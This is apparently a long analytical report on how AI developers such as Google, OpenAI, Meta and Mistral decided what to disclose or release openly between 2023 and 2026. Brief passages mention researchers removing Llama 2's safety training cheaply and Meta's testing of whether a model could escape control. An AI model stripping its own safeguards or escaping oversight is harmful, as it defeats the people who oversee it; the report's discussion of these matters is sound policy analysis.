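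Other developers also moved to summaries, after first showing their models' reasoning. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries for most users with Claude 4 in May. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries the same month, and programmers complained that they could no longer see where an answer had gone wrong. Anyone who runs OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can read all of their reasoning. OpenAI released them anyway, which suggests that it objects most strongly to revealing the reasoning of its best models.

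### Late and missing system cards

Unlike papers on methods, which help rivals, system cards mainly help people judge whether a model is safe. Yet by 2025 some companies were publishing system cards late or not at all, despite having promised them.

Google, OpenAI and five other companies told the White House in July 2023 that they would publish reports on the safety tests and limitations of significant new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and others made further commitments, which Fortune (2025) summarised as promises to "publicly report" models' capabilities and risk assessments and to reveal whether outsiders had helped with testing. The Seoul text was less strict than this summary suggests, because it set no deadline and let companies leave out information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

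Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that nothing had appeared a week later. Google also said that it regarded the release as experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card three weeks after the launch and a longer one at the end of April.

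In August, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Its claim about the commitments was defensible given their wording. Its "experimental" label is less convincing, because Google had invited the public to use the model and advertised its lead on standard tests, so people needed the risk information from the first day.

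| Model | Launch in 2025 | Document | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | System card on 25 February | None prominent |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short card in mid-April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | The model was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August | None prominent |

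The four usual causes explain late model cards less well than they explain withheld methods. Publishing a card would have given rivals little technical help, and safety is a reason to publish one. The most likely explanation is haste, because a company can launch a model as soon as it works, but writing up the tests takes staff and time. Competition would then be an indirect cause, because it makes companies less willing to delay a launch by three weeks. A company might also delay a card because of a bad test result, but the cards that eventually appeared contained no obviously embarrassing results.

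### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, compares developers systematically, which might give a more accurate picture of the industry than a few well-known lapses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) defined 100 yes-or-no indicators. They cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. A developer earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

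For the first edition of the index, the researchers searched public documents and gave companies a chance to dispute the results. For the second, they asked developers to supply reports, which they then published. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of the 19 companies they contacted did so. Under the new method, companies got credit for disclosing information to the index that they had never published. The second edition also left out the companies that refused, which were probably among the more secretive.

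| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 (10 developers) | 58 (14) | 40 (13) |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concluded that earlier progress had deteriorated, as the average score fell from 58 to 40. Most of that fall came from a change in the companies scored. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers, including xAI and DeepSeek, averaged about 22 in 2025. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. The researchers also changed the indicators, adding questions on subjects such as how companies acquire data, so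 even that smaller decline may partly reflect a harder test.

Changes in individual companies' scores are more informative. Meta's score fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37, drops too large for new questions alone to explain easily, while IBM's rose 31 on the same test. Meta also scored below OpenAI in 2025, although Meta released Llama 4's weights that year and OpenAI kept its main models closed. The index counts many disclosures besides weights.

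The five large American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That would also explain why most publish test results on abilities and risks, which customers want to see, but say much less about their methods or whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Such a leak can invalidate a score, as OpenAI found with GPT-4 and BIG-bench.

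### Disclosure becomes a legal duty

From 2025, legislators began to require some of the documents that companies had promised voluntarily.

| Rules | Start | What large developers must publish | What they can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises its risk assessments and any outside testing | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security |
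| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework | Comparable sensitive details |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | A summary of the training data and, where needed to control serious risks, summaries of safety documents | Most technical documentation, which goes to regulators or business customers |

The main duties in the two state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

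SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys a model, which directly addresses what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still argue that a preview is exempt, though this would be difficult to argue if the preview were open to the whole public. A company that removes sensitive passages must describe what kind of information it removed and why, which prevents the silent omissions that the Seoul commitments allowed.

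The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They record a model's architecture, size and training computation on a standard form and give the information to regulators on request. OpenAI had refused to publish these facts about GPT-4, and Jess Whittlestone had proposed independent checking at the time. The code's arrangement is similar, since officials can examine a model without giving its details to rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

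Laws of this kind mostly require companies to publish safety documents. None of the three requires a developer to release its weights or research papers, so Google could comply with all of them and keep its embargo.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published figures that competitors would have liked to see for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, before the company teaches them to follow instructions or reason at length. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

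The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, then averages the results. Lower is better. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for an unnamed model. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively, for the correct token.

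The trend over time reveals more than any single score. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come mainly from later stages of training. A rival deciding how to divide its budget in 2024 would have found that very useful to know.

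Pachocki admitted that the record would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI hoped developers would use the measure to agree on common limits to the pace of progress. In 2023 the company had cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold GPT-4's details, but in 2026 it argued that safety required disclosure, even though it still expected disclosure to help competitors.

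The admitted downside makes the safety explanation more credible, though other motives may have contributed. A chart of accelerating progress is good publicity. A limit based on pretraining loss might also suit OpenAI better than one based on another measure, such as computing power, and a company that proposes a measure has some influence over how others apply it. Government also played a part, as Sam Altman linked the publication to a White House accord under which developers had agreed to establish safety standards.

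OpenAI's new openness was also limited. The company did not publish how much computing each model had used, a figure that Raschka wanted to see on the chart and that OpenAI had also withheld in 2023. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the code sample is private. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so another developer's scores would not be directly comparable.

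Even so, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticises the company, thanked it for sharing "more than Anthropic did". Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would do the same. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He suggested that each start with the trend across its own models, which is useful even if it can't be compared with a rival's.

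## Meta's moves between open and closed models, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 until 2025, while OpenAI and Google were restricting access to their models and papers, Meta gave away larger language models on easier terms. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its next leading model, Muse Spark. Four months later it began releasing weights again, though not those of its best model.

### OPT and Galactica

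In May 2022 Meta published OPT, a family of language models built to match GPT-3 in size and ability. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the largest version, which had 175 billion, and the licence forbade commercial use. Meta also released its training code and its engineers' logbook, which recorded at least 35 manual restarts in about two months of training. Meta said it wanted to let more researchers study the harms of large models, and that it limited access to the largest one to prevent misuse.

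When Meta published OPT, it sold no language model and trailed OpenAI, so it had no sales or lead to protect. OPT is therefore weak evidence that Meta was committed to openness on principle, since every commercial consideration also favored publishing it.

On 15 November 2022 Meta put a free demonstration of another model, Galactica, on the web. Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts, and hoped it would summarise research and draft articles. Users quickly got it to invent references and write confident nonsense, including an article about bears in space. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, but left the weights available for download.

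Embarrassment explains Meta's decision to withdraw the demonstration website but not the weights better than fear of misuse does. Meta could monitor the website, so if it had mainly feared misuse, it would have had more reason to keep the website and withdraw the weights. Withdrawing the website did reduce casual misuse, however, because far more people will try a website than install a model.

### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

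Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth the size. Meta published a paper and code, but sent the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Meta again said it restricted access to prevent misuse.

On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models, and both removed copies. But people were also sharing the files directly with one another, so Meta had no central host to ask to remove them. Meta kept its approval process and said it still balanced responsibility with openness.

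Within two weeks, a volunteer had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. The Google memo leaked in May 2023 described such work as free labour that gave Meta an advantage.

In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak. They also complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note impersonating someone's son to ask for money.

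Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Anyone could download it, and most businesses could use it for free. The senators seemed to want the opposite, so government pressure did not determine Meta's decision. Zuckerberg said openness improves safety because more people can find and fix faults.

Meta released models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but delayed a 34-billion version, saying it had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The explanation is believable because Meta had no obvious commercial reason to skip a middle size.

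The licence also protected Meta from its largest competitors. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. This rule affected only a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple. Eight days after the release, Zuckerberg told investors that cloud companies reselling Llama 2 should give Meta a share of the revenue. Meta was already trying to get both wide adoption and some income from the largest users.

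### Zuckerberg's case for open models

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many tests. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He used "open source" in the industry's loose sense. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. AI will develop as operating systems did. Companies once sold closed versions of Unix, but the free system Linux became the standard because many developers improved it.
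2. Meta must not depend on a rival's closed technology. Its phone apps already depend on Apple, whose fees and rules, he said, had stopped Meta from offering some features.
3. A free alternative will become a standard only if many other companies use it and build tools for it. Meta therefore has to share Llama rather than keep it for its own products.
4. Competition will stay close, so giving away any one model surrenders little advantage.
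5. Meta does not live by selling access to models. As *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes him, "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue".
6. Openness is at least as safe as secrecy. Outsiders can inspect an open model, and large institutions with more computing power can use the same technology to stop small groups from misusing it. Closing the models would not keep them from hostile states, which could steal them.

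Mark Zuckerberg concluded that openness was good for Meta, for developers and for the world. He called it "the world's best shot" at spreading economic opportunity and security. Bloggers later quoted that line against him, as Intelligibberish did in *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story*.

Most of the argument is about Meta's interests, which makes it more believable as an account of motive but also means that the conclusion depends on Meta's circumstances. The fifth premise no longer holds if a company starts selling access, and the third matters less if the company no longer expects to set the standard.

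The safety premise is the hardest to assess. Inspection helps people find faults, but the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. The claim that big institutions will keep small attackers in check is strongest where defence takes about as much effort as attack. It is more plausible for spam, which a large company can filter, than for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill many people before anyone responds.

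Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that Meta was committed to open-source AI, but in an interview that April he had said that he had not committed to releasing everything, and would stop if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. When Meta later withheld a model, it departed from its usual practice and a general commitment, but it did not break a promise about that model.

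### Llama 4 and the change of strategy

In the July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, and described a third, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta advertised Maverick's high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. But it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version it released for download ranked 32nd.

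Meta never released Behemoth. It had written a long technical paper about Llama 3 but published less about Llama 4, and its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell sharply. Meta was already disclosing less while it was still releasing model weights.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*, Wang "drives AI decisions at Meta". The new team could change policy more easily because it had no stake in defending Llama.

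On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that would be more capable than people and would serve each user's own goals. He warned that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also wrote, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that Meta had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves".

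He gave investors two further reasons that day: some models were becoming too large for most other people to use, and Meta wondered whether sharing them was "primarily helping competitors". He also said that his thinking had not changed much and that he still expected to release leading open models.

The remark about competitors is the best evidence of a commercial motive from this period, because Zuckerberg had little to gain from admitting it. It also conflicts with the fourth premise he gave a year earlier, that Meta would lose little by giving away one model. By then Meta's openness had already helped a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 used a Llama model as the base for one of its own reasoning models.

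His point about size is less convincing, as it was when OpenAI made the same point about GPT-3. In October 2026 Meta released a model twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model and showed that it could run on two desktop computers.

### Muse Spark and Meta's first paid models

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and did not release its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first of a new family of models from Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Meta launched a stronger version, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July and made it available to developers through the Meta Model API.

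In early August, Meta launched Muse Code, a programming assistant that runs on Muse Spark 1.2. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) gives the standard price as $1.25 per million tokens a customer sends and $4.25 per million the model writes. A cheaper "Contributor" rate is $0.10 and $0.20, respectively.

Meta was now selling access to models, the business Zuckerberg had said it was not in. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, write that Meta had turned to models it could keep proprietary and charge people to use. Revenue therefore explains the closure fairly well, although the business being protected was one Meta was still building. In April, Meta had barely begun to sell access and still earned most of its money from advertising.

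Meta's competitive position explains less clearly why it kept Muse Spark closed. If companies tend to open their models when they are behind and close them when they lead, Meta should have opened Muse Spark, because it was still trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a company that has spent billions of dollars to catch up may act like a leader before it is one. If it expects to have a valuable model soon, it has reason to protect its methods and get customers used to paying.

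### Whether published tests supported the caution

Zuckerberg published no evidence of danger with his July 2025 letter to support the safety explanation for Meta's move toward closed models. He did not say which systems were improving themselves, by how much, or how Meta had measured the improvement. Meta's most recent published assessment at the time, of Llama 4, found no risk that the models would plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack.

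In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark with a safety report on the model and a revised policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The framework covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. An earlier version from 2025 covered the first two risks but not loss of control.

Under the framework, Meta's staff and outside experts first work out how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. They then test the model without its safeguards and give it one of three ratings:

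| Rating | What the model could do | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Its deployment could contribute substantially | Safeguards that Meta has tested and that bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Further development could itself contribute substantially, or deployment would make a catastrophe possible that nobody could otherwise cause, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release | The same safeguards before deployment, and further development only while catastrophic risk stays acceptable |

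Meta counts only outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. This resembles a test of marginal risk, but the baseline is a world without such AI rather than the models already available for download. Staff also compare each model with similar ones from other developers.

The framework applies to both open and closed releases. It neither forbids open weights nor requires Meta to publish the weights of a model it rates as low-risk, and it allows Meta to consider factors other than catastrophic risk. Meta could therefore close a model for purely commercial reasons without breaching the framework. The chief AI officer or a subordinate, the director of alignment and risk, decides on deployment. The board has general oversight, but the framework gives no outsider a veto.

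Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that tests of Muse Spark showed "strong safeguards" in every category of risk that Meta measured, and that the model lacked the autonomy needed to escape control. Some of the safeguards, such as product filters and automated monitoring of live traffic, were part of Meta's service, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them. The results therefore support Meta's decision to offer Muse Spark in its own apps, but they do not show whether an open release would have been safe.

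Meta's actions in 2025 and 2026 do not closely match its safety language. It became cautious about open release more than eight months before it published a safety report on the first of the new models, and the report's summary named no specific danger that ruled out publishing the weights. Zuckerberg may still have been sincere, because his warning concerned future systems and a developer can reasonably become careful before a danger arrives. But Meta did not say which ability would make it keep a model closed.

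### Muse Glimmer and the essay of August 2026

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained it by distillation, using text generated by the closed Muse Spark models. The model has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Storing each weight in four bits helped Meta shrink it to under 20 gigabytes, so it can run on a personal computer with one good graphics card. In Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer beat similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

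Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, the same day. He argued that the greatest danger is that a few institutions will control superintelligence, because absolute power has a poor record even when the people who hold it mean well. He therefore treated the "balance of power" as the foundation of safety. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes passages in which he contrasted Meta with laboratories that build AI mainly for companies and governments. He also defended distillation, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

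Zuckerberg's argument does not commit Meta to releasing the weights of its best model. He promised free versions for billions of people, with an auction to set prices for those who want more computing power, but Meta would still control a free service. Yet his reasoning about power would favour opening the strongest models most of all, since those would give their owner the most control.

Meta also promised that day to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.2. On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

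### Muse Spark Open and its licence

Meta kept its promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5 percent, are used to produce each token. This saves computing, but a user still needs enough memory to store all the parameters. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers have enough, with about a terabyte between them.

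Three days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) connects that launch with Meta's efforts to earn income from subscriptions as well as advertising. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If he is right, Meta had already replaced the model twice, with Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, before releasing it openly.

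Meta has used three quite different licences for its main open releases since 2023. The terms in the last column are based on Lambert's reading of the Muse licence.

| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own |
| Who needs separate permission | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date | Nobody | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month that deploy the model |
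| Forbidden uses | A list set by Meta | None | A list set by Meta |
| Credit | A copyright notice with each copy | Existing notices with each copy | "Built with Muse" displayed on products |
| Training other models on its outputs | Forbidden, except for improving Llama 2 itself | Allowed | The licence's conditions also cover the outputs |

The limit on revenue affects many more companies than the limit on users did. A software firm with a million customers and sales of $30 million a month could build a product on Llama 2 without Meta's permission, but would need permission to build one on Muse Spark Open. Llama 2's limit applied only to a company's size on one date, so a start-up that outgrew the limit later did not need permission. Lambert notes that the new licence allows internal research and applications, and Meta describes the commercial terms as "limited" but free for many developers.

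The clause on outputs appears to conflict with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier. Lambert thinks the clause leaves developers unsure whether they can safely train another model on text from Muse Spark Open. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only serious violations, but he considers the licence's complexity an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

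Muse Glimmer passes White and colleagues' test of openness, while Muse Spark Open fails it, as Llama 2 did. Neither Muse model is open-source AI. Griffin and Wagner note that even Glimmer's users don't get everything used to make it.

The licences fit a commercial motive. Meta put no conditions on the small model, which earns little from customers who can run it at home, and put revenue limits on the large one, which most customers will rent from a cloud company. Lambert says that other developers use similar limits to get a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell their models. Zuckerberg had wanted the same arrangement for Llama 2.

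### Why Meta reopened

The obvious explanation for Meta's return is that it was behind its rivals, and its position in August supports this. ABC News reported that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese start-ups were ahead in open weights, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

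But Meta had also been behind in April, when it closed Muse Spark. Its rank alone cannot explain both decisions. Three other circumstances had changed by the autumn:

- Meta had newer models to sell. Lambert places Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Giving away an older model would therefore cost it fewer sales.
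- Demand for open models had grown. Reuters attributed this to businesses' worries about the cost of AI and about security incidents involving closed models. After a hacking attack, Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese open model because the closed ones restricted cybersecurity work.
- Better open models already existed. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

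Together, these changes suggest that Meta had begun to treat paid access and downloadable weights as separate markets. It kept its best model closed for the paid market, where it was near the front, and gave away an older one in the market for downloadable weights, where it was behind. Google had divided Gemini and Gemma in the same way. The economic studies predict this kind of competition, but Meta chooses which model to give away based on revenue.

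The existence of better open models also fits the safety explanation, because releasing another open model then adds less risk. In explaining Meta's new policy, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of "security and performance" (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He thus gave safety as one reason, but his statement doesn't show whether it mattered more than performance.

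Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training to resist misuse when it runs without Meta's filters. Lambert estimates that this lowered the model's score on a widely used index of ability by about one point. Accepting that loss suggests that Meta cared about more than winning developers. But the protection may not last, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Llama 2's largest chat model for less than $200.

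Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different name from the one it had used in April. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The April framework called for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" and a prompt update when Meta moved a model from closed to open release. "Timely" sets no deadline, so Meta could publish the report later without clearly breaching those terms. But if a reviewer finds a mistake, Meta can delay or cancel a closed launch, while it cannot recall weights it has already released. The case for publishing the full report before release is therefore stronger for an open model than for a closed one.

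Governments seem to have had less influence. Zuckerberg asked the United States to lower barriers to open models, and Wang said that the centre of open-source AI should stay there, but both were trying to persuade the government rather than obeying it. Kitson links the release of Muse Spark Open to the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Muse Glimmer might qualify for the exemption, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict users by size or require a separate commercial licence.

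The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with 42 billion active parameters reaches that level after about 40 trillion tokens, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on roughly that many tokens. If Meta had wanted the exemption for its larger model, it would at least have chosen the licence it had already given Glimmer.

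## Mistral, Stability AI and xAI: open releases and paid models, 2022 to 2026

Meta used its advertising income to fund the models it gave away. The start-ups Mistral, Stability AI and xAI had no comparable business and relied mainly on investors' money when they released their first models for free. Each later had to decide what to charge for.

### Mistral's open and paid models

Three French researchers who had worked at Google and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. That September they released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a bare download link on X. The 7-billion-parameter model came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which let any company use it commercially. Mistral's business reason, quoted in The Next Web (2023), was that customers can adapt open models to problems that "black-box models" can't solve.

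Mistral planned from the start to sell models. In its launch post, Mistral AI promised to "release the strongest open models in parallel to developing our commercial offering". The commercial offering would be proprietary models that customers could install on their own machines, with access to the weights and code. Given these plans, the promise probably meant that Mistral's open models would beat other companies' open models, rather than that Mistral's best models would be open. On that reading, Mistral was free to keep its best model proprietary.

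Mistral has changed the terms for its larger models repeatedly since then.

| Model | Date | Could anyone download the weights? | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Yes | Free |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | No | Paid |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Yes | Paid |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | No | Paid |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Yes | Free |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Yes | Free, with exceptions for high-revenue companies |
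| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Yes | Free, except for companies that sell access to hosted models |

Mistral Large caused the most anger. Mistral launched it on 26 February 2024, along with a partnership in which Microsoft would supply computing power and sell Mistral's models to its cloud customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Mistral had said on its website that the model would not be open. Users noticed that Mistral had removed the words "Committing to open models" from the site. Sifted's *Mistral’s deal with Microsoft is causing controversy* (2024) explained that much of Mistral's goodwill in France came from its promise to be a European, open-source alternative to the American giants, and critics thought the deal would strengthen those giants instead.

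Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied two days later that the company was still working on open models but had little computing power, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and French AI startup Mistral announce collaboration* (2024). That shortage doesn't explain why Mistral withheld the weights of a model it had already trained, though it could delay the next open model.

Mensch was more convincing when he played down Microsoft's influence. He called Microsoft a reseller that had made a small investment. SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024) put the investment at €15 million ($16.3 million), to convert into shares at the next funding round. At Mistral's recent valuation of nearly $2 billion, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of the company. Mistral had also begun selling a closed model, Mistral Medium,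 in December 2023, more than two months before it announced the deal. The deal gave Mistral another way to sell models it had already decided to keep closed, so the need for revenue explains the closure better than pressure from Microsoft does.

For the rest of 2024 Mistral often published weights but charged businesses to use them. In May it released Codestral, a model for programmers, under a licence that allowed testing, research and personal use but no commercial supply, even free of charge. In mrfakename's *License*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked whether Mistral would switch to an open-source licence, and another advised developers to "Stay away from these models". Mistral published Large 2 under similar terms in July, a day after Meta released Llama 3.1. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, judged it less open than Meta's model because companies had to pay for commercial use.

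Under these terms, researchers could study and improve Mistral's models at no cost to the company, which kept the commercial income. The terms also made the models less attractive to the developers Mistral had won over with its first release. In January 2025 Mistral announced that it would phase out the research-only licence and return to Apache 2.0 for its general-purpose models.

Mistral did not apply this to every model. It kept Medium 3 closed that May, though customers could pay to run it on as few as four of their own graphics processors, according to Willison (2025) in *Medium is the new large*. A bank could therefore keep its data in-house without Mistral publishing the weights. This was close to the commercial line the company had described in 2023.

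### Why Mistral reopened its largest model

On 2 December 2025 Mistral released Large 3, its most capable model, under Apache 2.0. The company wrote in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) that open-sourcing its models "empowers the developer community and puts AI in people's hands". The same reason would have applied in February 2024 to Mistral Large, which it did not release openly, so it doesn't explain why the company changed its policy.

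Two changes in Mistral's business offer a better explanation. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, so it depended less on selling access to one model. It was also earning money from services. VentureBeat reported that when a general-purpose model fails at a customer's task, Mistral sends engineers to adapt a model for it. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, said that if the best closed model can't do a customer's task, the customer is "essentially stuck". A company that sells adaptation benefits from free weights, as a hosting company does, because each new user is a possible client.

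*Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mensch made this argument to customers in July 2026, warning businesses that closed providers keep their data and compete with them. It adds that the warning led into a pitch for Mistral's own products. Mensch may be right, but because he profits from the warning, it is weak evidence that Mistral is open on principle.

### Mistral's policy in late 2026

Mistral still restricted commercial use of some models after Large 3. Later in December 2025 it released Devstral 2, a model for programmers, under a modified MIT licence, another standard open-source licence. The changes excluded high-revenue companies. In April 2026 Mistral also released Medium 3.5, a general-purpose model, under a modified MIT licence. The Decoder reported that the changes created exceptions for high-revenue companies and broke with the Apache terms of Large 3 and Small 4. Six weeks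 earlier, in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), the company had described that smaller model's Apache licence as "continuing our commitment" to open AI.

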